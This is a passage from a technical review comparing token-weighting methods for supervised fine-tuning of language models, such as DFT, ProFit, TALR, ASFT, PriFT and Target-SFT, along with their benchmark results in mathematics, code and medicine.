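DFT gives a token with a probability of 0.5 half its normal weight, and a highly improbable token still keeps a little. *ProFit* (2026) instead uses a hard mask, giving full weight to tokens above a probability threshold and none to the rest. Liu, Wu and colleagues argue there that improbable tokens are mostly replaceable wording. To check this, they asked Gemini-3-Pro to label the tokens in several reference answers as either core to the reasoning or trivial, and used Qwen3-4B-Base to compute their probabilities. Core tokens clustered at high probabilities, while trivial ones had a long tail of low probabilities. By a statistical test, such a difference would arise by chance about one time in a million. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that the tokens that DFT-trained models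 gave the lowest probabilities were generally punctuation and function words such as "the" and "let".

The test shows that the two distributions differ, but it doesn't measure what share of improbable tokens is trivial. The probabilities also came from a frozen pretrained model, so the result would equally support masking with a frozen base. An ablation by Liu and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Training only on tokens below the threshold worked worse than standard fine-tuning, while training only on those above it worked better.

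The models were trained on 2,000 instruction examples, and their scores were averaged over five benchmarks. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 41.4% with standard fine-tuning, 50.3% with DFT and 52.3% with ProFit. On two models outside the Qwen family, DFT did worse than standard fine-tuning, and ProFit did better by at most half a point. Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.7% with standard fine-tuning, 22.4% with DFT and 27.0% with ProFit, while OLMo-2-7B scored 28.0%, 27.1% and 28.5%, respectively.

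Whether improbable tokens are trivial depends on the field. In *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored biomedical articles with a 70-billion-parameter model and compared improbable tokens scattered through easy text with those in long difficult runs. Names of biomedical entities made up 12.5% of the scattered tokens and 60.9% of the tokens in runs. In the mathematics dataset NuminaMath-CoT, the shares were 3.0% and 3.2%. ProFit's assumption that improbable tokens are trivial may therefore hold in mathematics but fail in medicine.

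Tang and colleagues weight each token by its probability divided by the average probability in a window of up to 256 tokens around it, capped at 1. A token with probability 0.10 gets a weight of 0.115 where the average is 0.87, and 0.50 where the average is 0.20. On a task of predicting how a chemical changes gene activity, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with this rule reached an accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.56 for standard fine-tuning and 0.49 for DFT. Giving extra weight to whole responses with difficult stretches raised the accuracy to 0.70. The method thus recovered much of what DFT had discarded without changing the scoring model.

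*SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) introduced Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR) for a different purpose, to limit the loss of general ability when a model specialises. Wang and colleagues write the weight as p raised to the power 1/τ, where τ adapts during training. A τ of 1 gives DFT's weight, and a τ of 0.5 gives p squared, so a token with p = 0.02 has a weight of 0.0004. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* sets τ at each step to the median of the average response losses in the batch. As training lowers those losses, τ shrinks and the weights of improbable tokens fall even faster.

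*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a floor of 0.01 to keep the weights of improbable tokens from vanishing. A token at the floor contributes one hundredth of its standard fine-tuning loss, which gives its probability some chance to recover. The version in the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) instead divides each weight by the sum of the weights. This keeps the total constant but leaves the weights of improbable tokens just as small relative to the others.

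*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) compared these methods for teaching Qwen3-4B Galician. Standard fine-tuning had a tie-adjusted win rate of 89.0% against the original model, where 50% means no difference, but it lost an average of 14.3 points on four general benchmarks. DFT had a win rate of 80.0% and gained 2.4 points on the benchmarks. TALR had a win rate of 77.5% and lost 0.9 points, nearly the same as standard fine-tuning with a small learning rate (77.5% and a loss of 0.7 points).

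*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Group Fine-Tuning, which removes DFT's discount on moderately probable tokens. Below a probability threshold, a token's weight equals its probability, as in DFT, and above it the weight is 1. The aim is to limit updates on extremely improbable tokens while letting the model learn new knowledge from the rest at full strength. GFT differs from ProFit's mask only below the threshold, where ProFit sets the weight to 0. The table compares the weights, using illustrative values of 0.3 for the ProFit and GFT thresholds and 0.5 for TALR's τ.

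| Current probability | DFT | ProFit | TALR with floor | GFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |

GFT's results don't isolate the effect of this rule, because the method also trains on groups of eight responses per question: one demonstration, three from a 72-billion-parameter teacher and four from the learner. It rewards each response relative to the group's average. Over the six mathematics benchmarks in Gan and colleagues' main table, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averages 54.9% with GFT, 52.5% with GFT without the teacher's responses, and 49.7% with DFT. For DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, the averages are 41.3%, 39.1% and 40.8%, so GFT beat DFT on that model only with the teacher's responses. The best evidence that the weighting rule contributes something is that training became much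 more volatile without it.

The ranking of these methods depends heavily on the base model. Li, He and colleagues tested three of them on code, using unweighted LoRA fine-tuning as the baseline. LoRA trains small added matrices and keeps the original parameters fixed. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the baseline averaged 30.2%, DFT 32.8%, ProFit 33.3% and TALR 34.7%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the baseline scored highest at 45.7%, followed by ProFit at 44.2%, TALR at 40.7% and DFT at 40.0%.

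### When the scores depend on the training they guide

The main objection to scoring with the current policy is the feedback loop that Zhu and colleagues describe. The scores determine the weights, and training with those weights changes the scores, so a discounted token tends to stay improbable and therefore discounted. Over time, the weights may reflect the course of training more than the demonstrations.

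DFT can fail to correct drift that standard fine-tuning would correct. Suppose that demonstrations continue a context with token A half of the time and token B the other half, and that updates elsewhere have moved the learner's probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2). Standard fine-tuning lowers A's logit by an amount proportional to 0.3. Under DFT, each demonstration of A raises A's logit in proportion to 0.8 × 0.2, and each demonstration of B lowers it in proportion to 0.2 × 0.8, so the two cancel and the learner stays at (0.8, 0.2). If A were even slightly more common in the demonstrations, DFT would push the learner further towards A and eventually make it collapse onto that token.

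The penalty in Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT) adds the missing correction. In the example, if the base model gives A and B equal probabilities, the paper's λ of 0.05 makes the penalty pull A's logit down by 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015. This pull is a twentieth as strong as standard fine-tuning's, but DFT doesn't push the logit the other way. The current policy still sets the token weights, and the penalty limits how far they can move the model from the frozen base.

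Zhu and colleagues found the largest benefit in medicine. The base model, LLaMA-2-7B, had a mean accuracy of 31.4% over three benchmarks. After training on 10,000 medical questions, it scored 33.4% with standard fine-tuning, 29.2% with DFT and 42.0% with ASFT. DFT also moved the model much further from the base than ASFT did. The penalty alone doesn't account for the gain, since adding it to unweighted fine-tuning gave only 31.0%. With 100,000 examples, the gap between DFT and ASFT was smaller, at 38.1% and 40.0%. The paper elsewhere gives DFT's accuracy with 10,000 examples as 26.0%, so differences of two or three points in these results deserve caution.

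In mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B, ASFT scored 1.0 point higher than DFT after 10,000 examples, 0.5 lower after 30,000 and 4.5 higher after 100,000. In tests by Gan and colleagues, ASFT's average across six benchmarks was 1.8 points higher than DFT's on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but 6.1 points lower on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. So anchoring doesn't reliably improve DFT where the base model is already strong.

Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty on distance from the base with a share of the standard fine-tuning loss. The weight then becomes p plus a constant, much like TALR's floor, and training pulls the model back toward the demonstrations instead of the base. Medical accuracy ranged from 34% to 37% depending on the constant, and the penalty did better at every setting. In mathematics, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 16.8% as the constant rose from 0.01 to 10.

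The penalty needs the base model's predictions throughout training, so ASFT loses DFT's advantage of needing only one model. Memory use for LLaMA-2-7B rose from 39 to 88 gigabytes. A LoRA version avoids most of this increase because switching off the added matrices recovers the base model. It scored 39.5% on the medical benchmarks. Anchoring also doesn't remove the dependence on the model's prior knowledge, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. If a demonstration contains a fact to which the base model assigns a low probability, DFT gives it little weight at first, and the penalty then pulls the trained model back towards the base model's predictions.

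## Scoring with the frozen starting model

Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning limits how far the learner drifts, but the learner still scores its own training data. PriFT scores the data with the unchanged starting checkpoint instead. Before training, the developer runs every demonstration through this checkpoint once and turns the resulting probabilities into weights that stay fixed throughout training. Wang and colleagues interpret a token's score under the checkpoint as its "prior support", meaning how well the token fits the model's knowledge from before the new task. They expect training on well-supported tokens to disturb less of that knowledge.

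### The same rule with two scorers

Wang and colleagues ran their 10,000-example medical test of LLaMA-2-7B under five weighting rules, using scores from the model being trained and then scores from the frozen starting model. The table gives mean percentage accuracy over three medical benchmarks. The untuned model scored 31.4%, and the model fine-tuned without weighting scored 33.4%.

| Weighting rule | Current policy | Frozen base | Gain |
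|---|---|---|---|
| Weight each token by its probability | 29.6 | 35.8 | 6.2 |
| Keep the more probable half of tokens | 27.3 | 30.6 | 3.3 |
| Keep the less probable half | 33.8 | 35.7 | 1.9 |
| Keep the half with higher entropy | 31.0 | 33.9 | 2.9 |
| Keep the half with lower entropy | 24.3 | 27.4 | 3.1 |

Scoring tokens with the frozen base model worked better than scoring them with the current policy under every weighting rule. Three rules beat unweighted fine-tuning with frozen scores, but only one did with current-policy scores, and by just 0.4 points. Accuracy was low in absolute terms, though, and guessing would get about 25% because most of the questions offer four options.

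Under both scorers, training on the less probable half of the tokens beat training on the more probable half. Training on only the more probable half left the model worse than it was before training. This counts against PriFT's assumption that well-supported tokens are the ones to learn from. It also conflicts with the ProFit ablation on general instructions, where Liu and colleagues found the opposite at every threshold they tried.

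With frozen scores, weighting tokens by probability and keeping only the less probable half of a response finished within 0.2 points of each other, although the first rule favours probable tokens and the second excludes them. The size of the gradients may explain part of this. The learner has almost nothing left to learn from a token it already predicts with probability 0.99, so the half that the second rule drops may contain little training signal. Probability weighting also concentrates on such tokens less than it seems to, because at the first step a token's weighted gradient is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a token at 0.5 but only 0.01 for one at 0.99. Both rules therefore train on moderately probable tokens.

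### Drift and the self-reinforcing loop

Wang and colleagues report three problems with current-policy scores, all from medical runs with LLaMA-2-7B. The first is that the scores drift early. The team trained the model with DFT and compared its probabilities with the frozen base's on response tokens from 64 held-out examples. The correlation fell to about 0.8 and the average gap rose to about 0.18, with most of the change coming at the start of training.

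Fine-tuning is supposed to change a model's predictions, so drift alone doesn't show that the new scores are worse. For the second diagnosis, they examined the direction of the change by sorting the held-out tokens into five equal groups by initial probability and tracking each group's median. Under DFT, the medians of the groups that started highest moved rapidly towards 1, while the lowest group's median moved towards 0. Unweighted fine-tuning had a much weaker version of the same effect. The stronger effect under DFT fits the feedback loop that Zhu and colleagues describe.

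Two other groups found similar concentration in mathematics. Yu and colleagues measured the entropy of fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B as they answered AIME24 problems. Entropy rose slightly after unweighted fine-tuning and fell after training with several methods that favour probable tokens, most sharply with DFT. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* found that, during training, DFT raised the model's confidence in its top choice fastest and moved the model furthest from the starting checkpoint.

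The five rules in the medical experiment allow a rough check of the loop explanation. Three of them favour tokens that are easy for the scorer, which is where a loop should form. The other two favour hard tokens, so a token tends to drop out of the selected half once the learner predicts it well, which lowers its weight instead of raising it. Freezing the scores added 3.1 to 6.2 points under the first three rules and 1.9 and 2.9 points under the other two. The larger gains under the first three fit the explanation, but the loop can't account for the gains under the other two, so frozen scores must help in another way too.

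### Freezing a later checkpoint

In their third diagnosis, Wang and colleagues tested whether the frozen base works well only because its scores stay fixed, in which case any frozen model would do. They trained several reference models with DFT on different numbers of medical examples and froze each one. They then trained a new learner from the original checkpoint on a separate set of 10,000 examples, using one of these references to set the loss weights.

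The original checkpoint gave the best result. A reference trained on only 2,000 examples was substantially worse, and accuracy kept falling as the references trained on more data. With the most heavily trained references, the new learner did worse than with its own changing scores. Training on medical questions made the references less useful as scorers, although it might have been expected to help them recognise useful medical tokens.

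DFT probably causes much of this by distorting the probabilities. If it has already pushed most token probabilities towards 0 or 1, freezing the model preserves those extremes. Accuracy fell less when Wang and colleagues prepared the reference models with unweighted fine-tuning instead, which supports this explanation. But accuracy still fell, so training on the task seems to make a scorer less useful even without the loop.

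They also tried scorers between the two extremes. After each step, they updated the scoring model's parameters to ρ times their old value plus (1 − ρ) times the learner's. A ρ of 0 gives DFT, and a ρ of 1 gives the frozen base. When ρ is close to 1, the scorer follows the learner slowly. In a run of 390 steps, about the length of their mathematics training, the starting parameters make up 2% of the final average if ρ is 0.99 and 68% if it is 0.999.

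On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Pass@16 generally rose with ρ, and no moving average beat the frozen base. Smoothing out the learner's step-to-step fluctuations therefore helps but isn't a substitute for the original model's scores. The two endpoints, DFT and the frozen version, both have an Avg@16 of 31.4% on this model, so mean accuracy can't have been the reason for choosing between them.

### Two rules for turning frozen scores into weights

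PriFT has two versions. PriFT-prob applies DFT's rule to the frozen base, so a token's weight is the probability the base assigns it. PriFT-mass bases the weight on how the token ranks among the alternatives. It adds up the frozen base's probabilities for all tokens that are no more likely than the demonstrated one, including the demonstrated token itself. If the total is at least 0.5, the demonstrated token gets a weight of 1, otherwise 0.

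In the invented example below, the first three rows share a context in which the base model spreads its probability over five tokens, and the last two share a context in which it puts most of its probability on a single token.

| Base's probabilities in the context | Demonstrated token's probability | Total for tokens no more likely | PriFT-prob weight | PriFT-mass weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1 |
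| 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |

A token with probability 0.25 gets full weight in the first context and none in the second. The base model's top choice always gets full weight, even when that token's probability is low. Wang and colleagues chose this rule because raw probability favours trivial continuations, such as function words and formatting, over harder tokens that carry knowledge or a step of reasoning.

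Apart from exact ties, PriFT-mass trains on the tokens in a demonstration that the base model could produce under top-p sampling with p set to 0.5. Top-p sampling is a common way to generate text, and this setting is fairly cautious because the model samples only from its most likely tokens, using just enough of them to cover half of the probability.

The two versions also lead to different endpoints. Suppose the demonstrations continue a context with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the base gives them probabilities of 0.35 and 0.45. PriFT-prob moves the learner to about (0.64, 0.36), which is shifted from the data's frequencies towards the base's probabilities. PriFT-mass keeps both tokens at full weight, so the learner ends at the data's (0.7, 0.3). If the base instead gives A a probability of 0.1 and B 0.8, PriFT-mass drops A completely, whereas PriFT-prob still gives it a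 tenth of its normal weight. PriFT-mass therefore lets the learner pick up more new knowledge where the base is uncertain, but less where the base is confident and wrong.

The cut-off is set to 0.5, which is around where performance peaked in tests on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A cut-off of 0 would give ordinary fine-tuning, and a cut-off of 1 would leave the model untrained.

### Mathematics results

PriFT-prob differs from DFT only in which model scores the tokens, so comparing them extends the medical test to mathematics. Wang and colleagues ran both on seven models, using 100,000 training examples for the main comparison. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, in per cent.

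| Model | Avg@16: untuned | DFT | PriFT-prob | Pass@16: untuned | DFT | PriFT-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.0 | 35.9 | 39.7 | 64.1 | 53.9 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 29.9 | 36.4 | 36.7 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.5 | 32.5 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 54.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.1 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 57.3 | 54.2 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 18.5 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 44.3 | 46.1 |
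| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.0 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 43.8 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 16.2 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 47.5 | 45.3 | 49.3 |

The frozen base raised Pass@16 on all seven models, by an average of 7.7 points, but its effect on Avg@16 averaged only half a point. DFT had the higher mean accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B, and the two methods were level on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. So in mathematics, the frozen base mostly preserves the range of problems the learner can solve, and does much less for its accuracy on a typical attempt.

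The endpoint calculations predict this advantage in coverage. After DFT, six of the seven models solved fewer problems in 16 attempts than before training. After PriFT-prob, only Qwen3-8B-Base did. Neither version of PriFT matched that model's untuned Pass@16 of 66.4%, although both raised its mean accuracy.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PriFT-prob kept its lead of nearly 15 points in Pass@16 when Wang and colleagues rescaled the weights and repeated the runs. They also varied the number of answers per problem from 1 to 64. DFT did well with a few answers but gained less from each additional one, so its disadvantage grew with the number of answers.

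PriFT-mass had a higher Avg@16 than PriFT-prob on all seven models. It reached 40.7% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 39.2% on Qwen3-8B-Base, ahead of every other fine-tuning method in the comparison, but DFT beat it by about half a point on Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B. The PriFT-mass results are also weaker evidence about the scorer, because they combine a frozen base with a new rule, and the comparison doesn't test that rule with current-policy scores.

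Freezing the scores of three other methods gave a similar pattern on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The methods were TALR; Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), which favours positions where the model is uncertain; and In-Distribution Fine-Tuning (IDFT), which combines probability with entropy. Pass@16 rose by 4.6 points for TALR, 5.6 for IDFT and 0.8 for EAFT. Avg@16 rose by less than a point for IDFT and EAFT, and fell from 32.0% to 30.7% for TALR.

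*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* describes an adaptive exponent that may explain TALR's loss. The exponent reduces the weight of improbable tokens more as training proceeds, but a token's score under the current policy can rise to offset this. If the exponent still depended on the learner's losses but the scores were frozen, a token with a frozen probability of 0.3 would go from a weight of 0.09 at τ = 0.5 to the floor of 0.01 at τ = 0.25, even if the learner had come to predict it well.

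The training data mattered as much as the scorer. Unweighted fine-tuning on ScaleQuest-Math, whose problems and solutions were written by a Qwen-family model, brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an Avg@16 of 40.1%, slightly higher than PriFT-prob with the main dataset. Trained on the same ScaleQuest-Math data, the model reached 46.7% with PriFT-prob and 43.6% with DFT. Weighting had less to correct because the demonstrations already suited the model being trained.

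With GSM8K, a set of 7,400 grade-school problems, as the training data, DFT again had higher mean accuracy than PriFT-prob (15.7% against 14.4%) but lower Pass@16 (42.8% against 49.4%). PriFT-mass beat both, with 18.8% mean accuracy and 53.0% Pass@16, but the untuned model scored higher than all three on both measures.

### Code and medicine

Scoring with the frozen base also improved single-attempt accuracy in code generation. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 35,000 Python exercises and tested one answer per problem, always taking the most likely next token. Mean accuracy over four benchmarks was 51.8% before training, 43.9% after unweighted fine-tuning, 42.2% with DFT and 55.3% with PriFT-prob. Since each problem got only one answer, wider sampling can't explain the 13-point gap between DFT and PriFT-prob.

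Much of PriFT's advantage here came from preserving the untuned model's existing ability. Every method lowered the score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, from the untuned model's 82.9%. PriFT-prob lowered it to 76.8% and DFT to 60.4%. On recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, PriFT-prob raised accuracy by about nine points over the untuned model, while DFT lowered it by five or six.

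The gain was smaller on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which already specialised in code. PriFT-prob averaged 43.0%, ahead of DFT (40.1%) but behind ASFT (45.3%) and the untuned model (46.0%). Only PriFT-mass improved on the untuned model, by 0.3 points.

In medicine, with LLaMA-2-7B and 100,000 training examples, ASFT had the best average at 42.4%, followed by PriFT-mass at 42.0%, PriFT-prob at 38.1%, unweighted fine-tuning at 33.5% and DFT at 31.6%. PriFT-mass led on two of the three benchmarks, and ASFT led clearly on the third. Wang and colleagues attribute PriFT-prob's weaker result to important medical terms to which the base model assigns low probability, a problem that PriFT-mass addresses.

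The gap between DFT and PriFT-prob here depends on which team's DFT result we use. Wang and colleagues' DFT score was 6.5 points below PriFT-prob's, but Zhu and colleagues had measured 38.1% for DFT with the same model and number of examples, which equals PriFT-prob's score. Wang and colleagues broadly followed Zhu and colleagues' setup, but something evidently differed. The 10,000-example test is better evidence for the frozen scorer because the two teams' DFT results nearly agree there, at 29.2% and 29.6%.

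ASFT's success also shows that a frozen base model can help through a penalty on distance from it, even when it doesn't supply the loss weights. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining such a penalty with DFT's weights to fine-tune a model with 744 billion parameters, while the largest model in the PriFT paper has 14 billion.

The form of the penalty affects how well the model learns new knowledge. Zhu and colleagues compare the full distributions of the two models, while the Palmyra penalty uses only the demonstrated token. The Palmyra penalty equals 0.1(r − 1 − log r), where r is the base's probability for that token divided by the learner's. Working out the gradient shows that the learner's probability p rises only while p is greater than 0.1(1 − r). A token that starts at 0.02 therefore stops rising at about 0.028, and if no other training moves it, it stays there however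 often the demonstration is repeated. Any token with a base probability below 0.025 stalls in the same way. A frozen weight of 0.02 would slow the learning of the token that starts at 0.02 but wouldn't stop it.

### Reinforcement learning afterwards

A checkpoint's potential for later reinforcement learning matters as well as its immediate score. Wang and colleagues trained four fine-tuned versions each of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-8B-Base for 100 steps with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each model wrote 16 or 32 answers to each problem, and training favoured the correct ones.

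| Fine-tuning method | 1.5B Avg@16 before | 1.5B Avg@16 after | 1.5B Pass@16 after | 8B Avg@16 before | 8B Avg@16 after | 8B Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 17.8 | 32.2 | 61.6 | 23.2 | 42.7 | 70.2 |
| DFT | 31.4 | 35.2 | 59.1 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 59.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 31.4 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 36.7 | 46.2 | 70.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 32.7 | 39.0 | 67.2 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 67.6 |

DFT and PriFT-prob had almost the same scores on both models before reinforcement learning, but finished 3.4 and 6.6 points apart. The difference in Pass@16 probably explains this gap. This kind of reinforcement learning needs at least one correct answer among the samples for a problem, because a group of equally wrong answers provides no training signal. A model that can solve more problems at least occasionally can therefore learn from more of them.

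Unweighted fine-tuning did well for the same reason. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it started 13 points behind DFT, finished three points ahead, and matched PriFT-prob's final Pass@16. Its mean-accuracy gap with PriFT-prob shrank from 13.4 points to 3.6. All runs had the same budget and stopped before convergence, so longer training might have closed the gap further. A run starting from the untuned model would have shown how much the fine-tuning stage contributed.

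### Results from a competing group

*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* provides the most useful outside check on PriFT, which it uses as a baseline for its own rival method. Its mathematics runs used about 10,000 examples, a tenth as many as the main PriFT runs, and sampled eight answers per problem at a lower temperature.

| Model | DFT Avg@8 | PriFT Avg@8 | DFT Pass@8 | PriFT Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
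| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.6 | 27.8 | 46.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.9 | 38.7 | 49.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 25.0 | 25.8 | 44.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.1 | 48.6 | 58.5 | 66.0 |

On every model, PriFT again solved a larger share of problems at least once than DFT did, by 4.6 to 10 points. Its effect on mean accuracy varied, and DFT led on the smallest model. Nearly all of that lead came from Minerva Math, where DFT scored 22.2% and PriFT 13.3%. Their differences on the other four benchmarks almost cancelled out.

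The two papers report conflicting results on whether PriFT preserves the base model's full coverage. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PriFT-prob raised Pass@16 above the untuned level on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but left it below that level on Qwen3-8B-Base. In the later tests, Pass@8 fell slightly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 61.1% to 59.8%, and rose on Qwen3-8B-Base, from 63.3% to 66.0%. The evidence that PriFT has better coverage than DFT therefore seems much stronger than the evidence that it has better coverage than the untuned model.

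For code, the rival group trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and got 59.0% with TALR, 58.0% with PriFT and 49.0% with unweighted fine-tuning. TALR uses scores from the current policy, but its weighting rule also differs from PriFT's, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring model.

In another experiment, the group compared two versions of its own scorer, a copy of the learner that sees the correct answer. One version was frozen and the other changed along with the learner. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, freezing the scorer raised Avg@8 from 29.8% to 32.9% but Pass@8 only from 54.9% to 55.7%, whereas coverage, which Pass@8 measures, usually gains most. On Minerva Math, the share of problems solved at least once was 10.7 points lower with the frozen scorer. Frozen scorers gave better overall results in both groups' tests, but the kind of benefit seems to depend on what information the scorer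 has.

### When the learner has outgrown the scores

Frozen scores do not reflect what the learner has learned during fine-tuning. PriFT-prob keeps discounting an initially unfamiliar notation even after the learner has learned it, whereas DFT would restore its weight.

The base model's scores do adjust within a response, because it conditions each token's score on the earlier part of the demonstration. After a proof defines an unfamiliar symbol, the base model may give its later uses a high probability. This reduces the problem for conventions explained in the demonstration, but not for a fact that appears only once, such as the name of a drug.

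*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* makes a related case for weights that change as the model learns. It argues that full-sized updates on examples the model has already mastered waste effort and add noise that slows progress on unsolved ones. The criticism is of unweighted fine-tuning, but it would also apply to a frozen weight near 1. It is weaker for individual tokens, because the gradient on a token's logit shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1, whatever the weight. Freezing the weights is a more serious problem for tokens that started out improbable.

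The results on the two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B fit this concern. DFT beat PriFT-prob by 2.6 points on the plain base model, which had an Avg@16 of 2.0% before training. PriFT-prob won by 2.8 points on the instruction-tuned version, which started at 18.5%. This may be because the plain model's initial scores reflected its unfamiliarity with the task and the expected answer format, and so soon went out of date. DeepSeekMath-7B fits less well. DFT also won there, although the model's accuracy before training was about the same as that of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where the two methods tied.

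Updating the scorer hasn't yet solved the problem. The medical references trained on 2,000 or more examples gave worse weights than the original checkpoint, and the moving averages did no better than it in mathematics. But both experiments used models that started with some competence at the task, and the references degraded most when trained with DFT. A fairer test of the objection would start with a base model that has little knowledge of the subject, update the scorer through unweighted training, and check whether the new scores restore weight to the facts that the old ones discounted.

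## Scoring with a stronger teacher

Scores from the current policy or the frozen base can't reliably distinguish a fact the learner never knew from a mistake, because either model may assign both an equally low probability. Making that distinction requires information from outside the learner. A person or a reference book could supply it, but a teacher model can score every token of a response in one forward pass.

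For this argument to hold, the teacher must have knowledge the learner lacks, and its mistakes must differ from those in the demonstrations. Higher benchmark scores alone are not enough. Suppose the learner gives a low probability to 1,000 tokens, of which 100 carry knowledge it lacks and 900 are slips or arbitrary wordings. If the teacher gives a high probability to 80 of the knowledge tokens and 45 of the others, 64% of those 125 tokens are worth learning. If it gives a high probability to 80 of the knowledge tokens and 180 of the others, the figure falls to 31%.

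### Four combinations of learner and teacher

Xie and colleagues plot the teacher's probability for each demonstrated token against the learner's, and divide the plot into four regions.

| Learner's probability | Teacher's probability | Likely reading | Treatment they propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Knowledge the learner lacks | Strengthen the training signal |
| Low | Low | Noise, or one of many possible choices | Relax the imitation |
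| High | High | A reliable token | Train almost as usual |
| High | Low | The teacher doubts a token that the learner expects | Mostly ignore the teacher |

Most tokens lie near the diagonal, where the teacher and the learner assign similar probabilities. Xie and colleagues use "rescue" for tokens that only the teacher gives a high probability, and "filter" for tokens that both models give a low probability. Many rescue tokens have a teacher probability close to 1.

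A high teacher probability is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The solution about the two Mondays contains 11 rescue tokens even though its reasoning is wrong. A teacher can assign a later step high probability just because it follows from an earlier mistake. Rescue tokens also tend to be structural, and an instruction-tuned teacher would assign those high probability because it was trained to lay out answers. Some tokens that seem to reflect missing knowledge may therefore reflect unfamiliar formatting instead.

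The treatment in the last row is also open to question. If the learner and the demonstration share a misconception that the teacher doesn't have, the token falls in this row, where the low probability the teacher assigns it has little influence.

### Two uses of a teacher

A teacher can set the weight on the demonstrated token, and it can also supply probabilities for the other tokens as alternative targets for the learner. When the demonstrated token and the learner's preferred token are both wrong, only the probabilities for the other tokens can correct the learner.

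The second job has its own risk, because the learner copies the teacher's mistakes. *Logits-Based Finetuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct. A word problem says that in 15 years the age difference between two people will be 30 years less than Finley's age. The teacher works out that Finley will be 55 in 15 years, but gives 55 as Finley's current age instead of 40.

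Their protection is to add the teacher's probabilities to a distribution that puts everything on the demonstrated token, and then rescale the sum to one. The demonstrated token gets at least half of the target, so it always remains the most probable choice, and the teacher's favourites divide the rest. With the 70B model as teacher, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 56.1% on GSM8K, compared with 54.1% after plain fine-tuning on the same data and 46.9% before training. It also needed fewer examples: half of the data with teacher probabilities beat all of it without them. (The paper's headline gain of 7.28 points over nine benchmarks is measured from the untuned model, so it says little about the teacher's contribution.)

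Mixing the demonstration and the teacher's probabilities equally protects against the teacher's errors but barely against errors in the demonstration. If the teacher gives an erroneous token a probability of 0.001, its target is still about 0.5. If the teacher gives 0.85 to a token that supplies a fact the learner lacks, its target is 0.925. A learner that starts at 0.02 on each token is pushed strongly toward both.

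### How Target-SFT builds its target

Xie and colleagues propose Target-SFT, which gives the teacher more influence where the learner assigns low probability to the demonstrated token. At each position, it builds a target distribution in three steps.

The first step sets the trust placed in the demonstrated token equal to the learner's current probability for it, p. Xie and colleagues derive this by giving trust a Beta distribution, a standard model for an unknown proportion, with p as the evidence for the token and 1 − p as the evidence against. The average trust is then p. The derivation shows what the choice assumes, but it can't show that the learner's probability is good evidence.

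The second step blends the learner's distribution with the teacher's. Each token v gets a score of

p(v)^(1−η) × T(v)^η,

where T is the teacher's distribution and η is between 0 and 1. The scores are then rescaled to sum to one. At η = 0 the blend is the learner's own distribution, and at η = 1 it is the teacher's. The formula comes from a small optimisation problem that rewards tokens the teacher finds probable and penalises distance from the learner, although Xie and colleagues simplify the exponents afterwards.

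The third step builds a target that puts weight p on the demonstrated token and weight 1 − p on the blend. The learner then trains towards this target with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

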